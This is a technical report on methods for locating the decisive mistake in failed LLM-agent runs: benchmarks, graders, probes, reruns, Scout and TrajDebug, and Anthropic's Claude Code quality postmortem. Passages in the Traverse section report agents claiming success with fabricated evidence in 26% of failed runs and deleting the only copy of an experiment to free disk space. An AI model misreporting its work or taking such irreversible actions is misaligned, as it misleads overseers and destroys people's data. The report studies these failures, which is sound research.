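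Most of the progress since 2025 comes from better models. Opus 5 reached 46.4% on the short logs just by reading them, and the graph raised this by 8.8 points, or 11 logs. Even simple formatting made a big difference for older models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short logs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

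The graph method chose a step within three of the labelled one in 84% of the short logs. These logs have at most ten steps, and that range covers up to seven of them, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

The direct-prompt results come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their best step accuracy on the long logs was 39.3%, with Claude Opus 4.8. Judging by the percentages, they tested only 28 long logs, so 39.3% is 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. Differences of a few points are therefore too small to rank the 2026 methods.

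A classifier can also score fairly well using only surface cues. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small one on cues such as a step's position, its length and signs of an error in its text. It found the right step in 36.5% of the short logs and 24.1% of the long ones (14 of 58, compared with 17 for the graph method). The classifier was trained on other Who&When labels, so it would probably do worse on another company's traces, but more expensive methods should at least beat its score.

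Scores are much higher on some newer data. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives the labels a firmer basis than an expert's reading. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution on the set's single-agent runs is "nearly saturated". But natural failures could be much harder to attribute, because an inserted error may stand out from the text around it and the original run had no other fatal problem. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even with inserted errors, some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

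### Changing a step and running again

A model's diagnosis from reading a log is unconfirmed. *DoVer* (2025) tests each suspected cause by changing the run accordingly and checking whether the change helps. A developer then learns whether a particular correction worked, which is more useful than a step number alone. However, the system must be able to save its state and restart mid-run, and adding this to two existing systems took considerable engineering work. Language models also made some of the judgments about whether a change had worked, so those judgments may be biased.

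Chen and colleagues describe a similar test in more detail. A model reads the trace and proposes up to three suspected steps, giving a reason for each and the output it should have produced. Software replays the run up to the suspected step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake. The method then checks whether the next three steps produce the expected output and whether the old problem returns.

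Adding this test raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3% when the model had the correct answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it didn't. With 220 traces, those gains are about seven and three more correctly identified steps.

Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because longer continuations add more random variation, and because other weaknesses in the system may ruin the run even after a good correction. These are good reasons, but both definitions of a decisive step depend on whether the whole run succeeds, which this test doesn't measure. In the travel example, the test would support both candidate steps, since a corrected calculator produces 50,000 and a corrected checker sends the figure back. The developer would know that both steps contain a real mistake, but not which one counts as decisive in the benchmark.

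Running the task to the end has the opposite problem, because an agent may succeed by luck. Suppose a run has ten steps, and restarting from any of them without a correction succeeds 40% of the time. A developer who tries a useless change at each step, with one rerun per change, has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6¹⁰). If the developer then blames the earliest step whose rerun succeeded, it will usually be a harmless early step.

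The remedy is to restart the run from the same step several times with the change and several times without it. If 16 of 20 changed runs succeed but 8 of 20 unchanged ones do, the change very likely helped. Testing one suspected step this way takes 40 reruns, so testing every step of a 50-step run takes 2,000.

Live tools also complicate reruns, because an agent that sends an email or issues a refund will do it again each time. Using stored tool results avoids this, but they cover only the calls the agent made in the original run. If the correction leads the agent to search for something else, no stored result exists. A simulated environment such as τ-bench can start each rerun from a fresh database, but few companies have a simulated copy of every system their agents can reach.

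### Finding the step without a rerun

Some methods try to predict what reruns would show. Cha and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and the one they tested on Who&When is a reduced version of it. To train the full classifier, they removed events from recorded runs, one at a time, and replayed the rest to measure how much each event mattered. The classifier learned to recognise important events from 13 features, such as how many later events depended on them. On types of run that it hadn't seen in training, its top five choices included 93% of the most important events.

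A developer could use such a list to decide where to try a few reruns. The 93% compares with the 45% that five random choices would have found. The result may not carry over to a live agent, because most of the runs were adapted from question-answering and similar datasets and the replays had no randomness.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small model on labelled failures. The model found the step responsible in 63.3% of test runs from the same collection as its training data, but in only 20.1% of runs from Who&When. So a team that trains such a model will probably need labelled failures from its own product.

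The small model was more useful when its scores were given to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of the Who&When logs by itself, and in 43.5% when its prompt included the small model's scores. The scores can help even when the top-ranked step is wrong, because the right step may be near the top of the list and the larger model can read the candidates and choose. Jiang and colleagues found smaller gains with four other attribution methods.

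The method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the step most likely to have introduced a failure by comparing each step of a new run with a collection of earlier failed runs. It doesn't need step labels, which each take half an hour of expert time, but someone still has to establish that the runs in the collection failed.

### What happens inside the models

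In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues studied whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, contain information about the right step even when the model names the wrong one. They tested seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. They recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained the probe to separate the labelled step from the others. For a new log, the prediction is the step with the highest score.

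The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs and 28.6% of the long ones, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt.

Zheng and colleagues then used a technique they call grafting to try to get this information into the answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. The researchers identified the heads that focused on the faulty step in the training logs, and those with the most influence on the answer. When the model reads a new log, the software combines signals from the first group to choose a step, then adjusts the second group to favour that step in the answer. Qwen's step accuracy rose to 30.2% on the short logs and 10.7% on the long ones.

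They conclude that the models contain the information but fail to express it. The grafting result supports this to some extent, since changing a few heads improved the answers. The probe results are weaker evidence because the probes were trained on Who&When labels and could have learned the same position and length cues as Cha and colleagues' classifier, which scored 36.5% and 24.1% without a language model. The probe's advantage over that classifier is about one log on a test set of 28 long logs. The study doesn't include a probe trained only on each step's position, which would help show how much the activations add.

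For now, a team would do better to use a stronger model instead of probes. GPT-5.6 Terra, with an ordinary prompt, beat every probe on both sets of logs. Probes could still be useful as a first check that takes little compute if a team runs an open model on its own computers. A team can't use them with models available only through another company's service, since such services generally don't provide activations.

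### Missing inputs

Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In the travel example, such a log would show the checker approving 32,000, but not whether the checker had received the amount in euros or an instruction to redo the sum. A reviewer therefore couldn't tell whether the checker was careless or the harness had left something out.

Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They also tested the effect of missing information on TraceElephant, whose traces include each agent's full input and a description of the system. A model found the responsible step 28% of the time when it read the whole trace, but only 16% when it read the outputs alone. Its accuracy in finding the responsible agent fell less, from 62% to 51%. A developer can avoid this loss by storing the inputs, but doing so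 raises privacy concerns, which lead some tracing tools to leave them out.

Early mistakes are hard to find even with the full trace. In Magentic-One's runs, the method Chen and colleagues used by default found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until several later steps have failed, and by then the trace contains many other problems that are easier to spot and blame.

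### Runs that may not have failed

All of these methods start from a run already known to have failed. In a live product, most users don't report failures, so a developer would have to apply the methods to runs that may have succeeded. The whole-log prompt for Who&When requires the model to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake, so it would blame an agent in every successful run too. The step-by-step method can reach the end without flagging anything, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on failures, so its false positive rate on successful runs is unknown.

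A team could first use a detector to select suspicious runs. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs. When the detector is set to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, they estimate that 25% of the runs it flags will be actual failures if 5% of all runs fail, and 6% will be if 1% of all runs fail.

Suppose the detector flags 100 runs at 25% precision, so 25 of them are real failures. Suppose the team then applies an attribution method that finds the right step in 47% of failures, as the graph method did on Who&When. The method would identify the right step in about 12 runs and the wrong step in about 13. In the other 75, it would report a decisive error even though the run had succeeded.

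## Traverse: finding the first mistake in a long run

When nobody knows whether a run failed, a grader has to judge whether it contains a mistake and, if so, where. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark that tests both abilities, and Scout, a small model trained to make both judgments. The researchers started with 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps, and human annotators marked the first mistake in every run that had one.

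Most of the runs (1,851) come from TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Another 565 are attempts to fix software issues from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 are analyses of biological data from the BixBench benchmark. Some of the traces come from TRAIL. The software and terminal agents used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so current agents may fail less often or in different ways.

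The September 2026 preprint is unfinished. It has placeholders for a figure and part of the analysis, and some totals disagree. For example, the benchmark has 600 software runs, but Rahman and colleagues say they selected them from the collection that contains only 565. The main result tables are complete.

### Three conditions for a wrong step

Annotators called a step wrong only if it met three conditions:

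1. The agent commits to a decision that changes the state of the task, and doesn't just read something.
2. The decision is wrong given the evidence available at that point, without hindsight.
3. It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

In the revenue run, step 3 clearly meets the second condition, because the agent had just read that the summary stopped on September 18. The first condition is harder to apply. The query reads data, but the agent also commits to a source by choosing the summary. An annotator who treats the query only as a read would mark step 5 instead, where the agent adds the three figures as if they covered the whole quarter.

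The third condition can't be meant literally, because 343 runs contain a mistake but still solved the task. Rahman and colleagues explain that a later step can offset an earlier error, so annotators must have marked steps that led in the wrong direction even if the agent could still recover.

Two annotators searched each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained it. The labelling screen for the science runs showed suggestions from language models. Annotators had instructions to check every step themselves, but two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

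People can agree much less on longer runs. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps and asked annotators to find the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Two people would rarely match by chance on runs this long, so 40.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

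### Where mistakes start

Rahman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 88 predefined types, grouped into ten families. The model also labeled each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. These are the four largest families.

| Family | Example | Share of all mistakes | New mistakes within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Running an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
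| Planning | Choosing a strategy that can't work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | Assuming something false about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Assuming that a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash also labelled the mistakes. Agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.66 for the family of mistake but only 0.30 for the exact type, so a ranking of the 88 types would mean little. Ten of the types never occurred.

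The table suggests that bad commands are mostly consequences of earlier mistakes, as when an agent keeps trying to run a program that isn't installed. A model labeled which mistakes were new and which were consequences, with a kappa of 0.64. However, people located the first mistakes, and these show the same pattern. Action mistakes make up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning mistakes together rise from 35% to 46%. This supports Husain and Shankar's advice to note only the first failure in each trace.

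*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also traced most failures to bad reasoning. It examined 1,184 failed terminal runs, using labels that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted and two people checked and corrected. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misread it, or acted without checking. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption. In one run, the agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program for getting administrator rights was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the requested folder and built everything somewhere else. The two studies share a benchmark and five models, so they are not fully independent.

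### Whether one mistake leads to the next

In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one in the software runs, and about 11 times as likely in the terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread through a run.

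Errors probably spread, but these figures would look much the same if they didn't. Suppose 90 of 100 equally long runs are easy, with 1% of steps wrong, and ten are very hard, with 60% wrong, and that within each run, one step has no effect on the next. Most wrong steps will still come from the hard runs, where the next step is usually wrong too. Across all 100 runs, 52% of the steps after a wrong step are wrong, compared with 3.5% of those after a correct step, a ratio of about 15 without any errors spreading. A fairer test would compare steps within the same run, or correct one mistake and rerun the rest.

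Gemini labelled 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% in the last third, which favours the spreading explanation.

Whether an agent recovers from its first mistake seems to depend on the kind of task. Agents still solved 72% of the software tasks in which they had made a mistake, but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software tests expose errors and confirm repairs. Acknowledging the mistake made almost no difference within either group. Software agents recovered 76% of the time either way, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they acknowledged it and 16% if they didn't. Rahman and colleagues call these findings directional, since the samples are smaller and the analysis is incomplete.

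Acting on a warning may matter more than acknowledging it. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

### Silent endings

In one run described by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work to the repository. Across all the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16.

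In many failed runs, even the last step shows no sign of the mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that was correct on its own (another passage in their paper gives 83.5%). The revenue run also ends this way, since step 10 accurately reports the result of step 6.

Part of this figure follows from how the annotators labelled the runs. About 43% of failed runs have no first mistake, which under the preprint's definition means that every step is correct, including the last. About 84 of every 100 failed runs end silently. Excluding the 43 with no wrong step leaves 41 silent endings among the other 57. So even when annotators found a mistake, roughly 70% of the runs ended without a visible trace of it, and a grader that reads only the last step would miss most failures.

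Rahman and colleagues describe the 43% as failures that build up gradually. That is probably true of some, but in others annotators may have missed a mistake, or the agent may have acted reasonably on misleading information. The last happened with Kiro's file searches, which returned nothing for a reason the tool's description didn't explain. In a run like that, a developer won't find a first mistake by the agent and should examine the tools and instructions instead.

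An agent's own report is no more reliable as evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence. The fabrication usually started when the run had become unrecoverable.

A run can also complete its task and still cause harm. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A model found 65 unsafe actions across the collection, three quarters of them irreversible. Either 3 or 14 solved runs included irreversible destruction, depending on which of two models judged the actions.

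Steps labelled correct contained 54% of the unsafe actions. This follows from the third condition, because deleting someone else's data may not get in the way of the task. A search for the first mistake therefore can't replace a separate check for harm.

### How well graders locate the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues gave six models the full runs and asked each for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. For runs that contained a mistake, the table shows how often each model named the labelled step, or one within three steps of it.

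| Grader | Software, exact | Software, within three | Terminal, exact | Terminal, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

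Landing within three steps of the label is weaker evidence of skill than matching it exactly, because random guesses land that close fairly often. The median software run with a mistake has 23 steps. In a run of that length, a random guess falls within three steps of the label about 28% of the time and matches it exactly only about 4% of the time.

Much of the difference between graders comes from how readily they report a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 scored worst on software because it reported no mistake in 68% of the runs that had one. When it did report a mistake in these runs, it was within three steps of the label 55% of the time, close to the 59% for GPT-5.5.

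A fixed guess that ignores the run's contents could also score well. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Rahman and colleagues say that first mistakes in Traverse are too spread out for a fixed guess to work. That is plausible, but they don't report how well a fixed guess scores.

Accuracy falls as runs get longer. On the science runs, which average only 12 steps when they contain a mistake, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% (24 of 38). Those tasks differ in other ways too, and the figure meant to separate length from subject is one of the placeholders. Five existing methods, tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also did worse on longer runs. They found 30% to 36% of the labelled steps in Who&When but only 3% to 13% in the much longer runs of LongRCA Bench. A new method from Zhang and colleagues reached 24.1% on those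 runs. It first collects suspicious steps, then retrieves the earlier instructions behind them to check whether the error was already there.

### Compared with flagging every run

Graders seem much better at noticing that a run contains a mistake than at locating it. The usual score for this is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best F1 was 69.9% on software (GPT-5.5) and 88.2% on terminal tasks (Claude Opus 4.6), but a program that flags every run would score only about 2.5 points lower in each case. Of the 600 software runs, 306 contain a mistake, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 51%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67.5%. Of the 721 terminal runs, 541 contain a mistake, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of about 85.7%.

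Judging from its precision and recall, GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the clean software runs and 80% of the clean terminal runs. Suppose 5% of a product's runs contain a mistake. In every thousand runs, a grader that performed as GPT-5.5 did on the software runs would flag 41 of the 50 bad ones, along with about 520 good ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right. Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of the clean software runs, but it missed most of the bad ones.

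Catching a failure while the agent is still working is even harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its flags were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when it was given just the task's name. Adding the task's main requirements raised the share it caught to 28.8%. Teams that monitor live runs should therefore give the monitor the full request, because many errors are visible only when the run is compared with what the user asked for.

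### How Scout learned to find mistakes

Scout is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, that Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs. The labels marked each step as correct or wrong without giving reasons, so the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write an explanation for every step. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels exactly. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Scout wrote four analyses of each run and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

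The difficulty was how to score an analysis. If Scout had to judge every step correctly to score, almost every analysis of a long run would get a zero, and Scout would have little to learn from. An obvious alternative is to average two recalls, the share of correct steps that Scout doesn't flag and the share of wrong steps that it does. Suppose a run has 35 correct steps and 5 wrong ones.

| Analysis | Correct steps left alone | Wrong steps caught | Average | Product |
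|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step wrong | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A clumsy attempt | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| A good attempt | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Under the average, a clumsy attempt scores less than calling everything correct, so a model that is just starting to learn would do better to stop looking for mistakes. Multiplying the two recalls removes this incentive. But the product is zero until Scout catches at least one real mistake, and if all four analyses score zero, training has nothing to prefer. Rahman and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run:

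reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

For runs with no mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout marks every step correct and 0 otherwise. This reward still gives no extra credit for finding the first mistake. In the example, an analysis that finds the last four wrong steps but misses the first scores the same as one that finds the first four.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models on 258 runs kept out of its training, and also on the runs in science, a subject it hadn't trained on. The preprint's tables don't include these scores, but the preprint does give detailed results for a different use, in which an agent attempts each task several times and Scout picks the one most likely to be correct.

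| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash picks | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro picks | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout picks | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. Its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 500. These are good results for such a small model, but choosing the best attempt only requires judging each attempt as a whole, so the results don't show that Scout can identify which step a developer should examine.

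### TrajDebug: following each error to the end

Long runs contain many errors that the agent later repairs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (August 2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, which came to 381, or 7.6 per run. The agents had repaired 62% of the errors other than the decisive one in each run. The paper's method, TrajDebug, therefore follows each error through the run before deciding which one to blame.

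One of their examples is a 49-step conversation in which an airline customer wants to change a booking and has $200 to spend. The airline's rules require all flights in a booking to have the same cabin class. At step 25, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class for $152. The system can't carry out this plan, and after a series of failed payments the agent hands the customer to a human.

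A language model first looks for conflicts at each step. It must quote both the agent's wrong statement and the text it contradicts, such as the rule about cabin class, and TrajDebug discards any suspected conflict that lacks either quotation. To keep long runs manageable, TrajDebug gives the model nearby steps in detail and distant ones as summaries. In the airline run, the model found 15 conflicts. TrajDebug then grouped those that broke the same rule or contradicted the same fact, which left nine errors.

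The next stage checks whether the agent corrected each error and whether the error left a lasting effect, such as an irreversible change or a correction that took more than half the run. Four errors remained. The earliest was at step 13, where the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. Given a final prompt, the model compared the four and chose step 25, as the human annotators had. The missing fee didn't make the task impossible, and the payment errors came from trying to carry out an impossible plan.

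Qi and colleagues compared TrajDebug with ordinary prompts on seven sets of failed runs. They created two of the sets, one of 400 customer-service runs and one of 86 software runs that average 120 steps.

| Method | Average of seven sets | Customer service | Long software runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, whole run | 25.7% | 42.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole run | 31.3% | 52.5% | 17.4% |
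| TrajDebug, using Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 52.8% | 24.4% |

TrajDebug clearly beat the same model with an ordinary prompt. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by just one run in customer service and six in software. Qi and colleagues didn't try the method with a stronger model, so it isn't clear how much it would help one. TrajDebug did better than the other methods on long runs. Across the seven sets, the other methods found the mistake in 35–50% of the shortest runs but in less than 15% of the longest, while TrajDebug found it in just over 20% of the longest.

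When an agent retried its failed tasks with advice from TrajDebug's diagnoses, its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. The percentages imply that it solved 28 of 57 failed tasks on the second attempt, compared with 24 when the advice came from an ordinary prompt. Some of those tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without any advice, but the experiment didn't include a plain retry for comparison. In a fairer test, the agent used advice from some tasks on others it hadn't yet tried, and solved ten more tasks out of 176.

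### Newer graders and restarted runs

An October 2026 study used Traverse's own prompt with newer models and checked their answers by restarting the agent. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed software runs by an agent using the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They restored the exact state of the computer at many points in each run and let the agent continue from there at least eight times. If V(t) is the share of attempts that succeed from the end of step t, the damage done by that step is

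drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t).

In one run, the agent was investigating a spacing bug in a plotting library. Of 32 attempts continued from the end of step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent ran a harmless file search because it had decided the problem was in a different part of the code. None of the 32 attempts continued from that point succeeded. Three of the four graders blamed step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, OpenAI's older o3 model, blamed a test that passed at step 49.

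This was typical. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 together gave 188 answers, of which 162 named a step. At 66% of the named steps, the agent's chance of success didn't drop, and only seven answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but there was also no drop at five of the ten labeled steps that Shen and colleagues could test.

The count of seven is a harsh measure because the method is imprecise. In simulations based on its results, the method recovered the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step caused half of the decline, so many runs had no clear answer. The 66% is more reliable because it comes from direct tests of the named steps, although 16 attempts on each side of a step can miss a small drop.

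A step can also be a mistake without lowering the chance of success. Suppose the agent in the revenue example picks the stale table in 30% of attempts and otherwise succeeds. When it picks that table at step 3, its chance of success falls from 70% to zero, so restarts would identify the mistake. If the harness always includes an instruction to use the summary, the chance is zero from the start and step 3 shows no drop, although using the stale table is still wrong. Because restarts show only where a run went worse than usual for that agent, they can't reveal a fault that it repeats every time, which may be the most important one to fix.

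The newest graders also raised many false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and in all 10 successful runs from a weaker agent. Some of these reports may be right, since successful runs can contain mistakes, but the human annotator found one in only 1 of the first 10. Claude Opus 5.5, which read the runs in the same format as the human, found none. It also found no mistake in 11 of 30 failed runs, while the human found none in 7.

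The false alarms matter if a team uses a grader to decide when an agent should start over. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the steps the graders chose would lower the success rate from 44% to between 36% and 41%, partly because it would throw away good runs. Restarting at the point where, by their measurements, a fresh start was the better choice would raise it to 57%. Finding that point took an average of 331 restarts per failed run. The first rough pass took about 111, and a developer might reasonably do that many for one serious failure but not for every suspicious run.

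## Claude Code in spring 2026: tracing a decline in quality

A fault in the harness can affect thousands of runs at once, even if the agent makes no mistake it should have recognized in any of them. In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that the agent had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

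| Change | In effect | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | A less intelligent agent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices, usage limits running out early |
| Length limit in the agent's instructions | April 16 to 20 | Less wordy output | Worse code |

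### Lower reasoning effort

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default was high, and some users waited so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and scored only slightly lower. The company made medium the default on March 4. Claude Code then sent the lower setting with each request, so the model reasoned less, and users soon reported that it felt less intelligent.

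Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and later added startup notices and a visible effort selector. Most users still kept medium effort, but this wasn't evidence that they liked it. When Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained the change on Hacker News as bcherny, one user replied that they hadn't known about it until output quality "nosedived" and they lost about a day of work. People also keep defaults because they forget about them or don't connect bad output with a setting.

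Suppose 85% of users keep medium effort when it is the default. If 85% would also keep high effort when that is the default, the figure measures only how rarely people change settings. A company could find out which level serves users better by running an A/B test of the two defaults and comparing what share of users keep each one.

The end date is less certain than the postmortem suggests. Anthropic says version 2.1.116 resolved all three issues by April 20, but its release notes for version 2.1.117 list a change from medium to high effort for Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The April 7 reversal may therefore have reached only some customers. If so, a developer who compared sessions before and after April 7 would have put many medium-effort sessions in the wrong group.

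### The bug that deleted reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of the history, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but they drop this copy after a period without activity. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny gives the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, where a single message after an hour's break could consume a significant part of the user's usage limit.

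To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug left the deletion switched on for the rest of the session, so each new request kept only the latest block of reasoning.

Suppose a user returns from lunch and asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent works out that the test is wrong, not the program, and edits the test. Two requests later, the edit is still in the history but the reasoning behind it is gone. The agent may now investigate the same failure again, or change the program to match the old test. If the user sends a message while the agent is using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current work disappears.

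The deletions also meant the history no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process it again. Anthropic believes this explains the separate complaints about usage limits.

A reviewer with a trace of only the model's outputs would see the agent explain its edit and then contradict it, and would probably blame the model.

A bug that affects a small share of all sessions can still spoil most of one person's work. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but some people use them constantly. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, Willison (2026) reported having 11 idle sessions open and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

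### The length limit and removing one line at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. It went live with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

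Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit made the code worse. An agent may use the text between tool calls to record findings and plans that it reads at later steps, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for them. Users of Opus 4.7 would also have had trouble separating the effect of the limit from that of the new model. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 offered a cleaner comparison, because they received the same instruction but hadn't just been released.

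Anthropic found the problem through ablation, which means removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each one. A developer runs a set of tasks with the complete instructions, then runs them again once for each line, with only that line removed. If the score rises without a line, that line was probably hurting performance. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release, and on one of them the limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

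Removing lines one at a time can miss a problem that two of them share. If both lines are there to keep responses short, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. This is relevant here because Anthropic attributes the harm to the length limit combined with other changes to the instructions. A developer who suspects such an overlap should also remove the related lines together.

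### Why a 3% drop is easy to miss

Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks with its old instructions and 67% with the new ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent tasks needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800.

With only 500 tasks per version, the test would show a significant difference about 17% of the time. In about 15% of these tests, the worse instructions would score at least as well as the better ones. A team could therefore run a careful evaluation, see no drop and release the change.

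A test needs fewer tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, because a hard task then lowers both scores. Suppose 6.5% of tasks are solved only with the old instructions and 3.5% only with the new. The difference is still three percentage points, but about 870 tasks are enough to detect it. Testing 20 lines this way would take 18,270 runs, including 870 with the complete instructions. At the 5% significance level, testing 20 harmless lines would also produce one false alarm on average.

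Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. A relative drop of 3% would lower the agent's success rate from 70% to 67.9%, and detecting that would require about 7,600 independent tasks per version.

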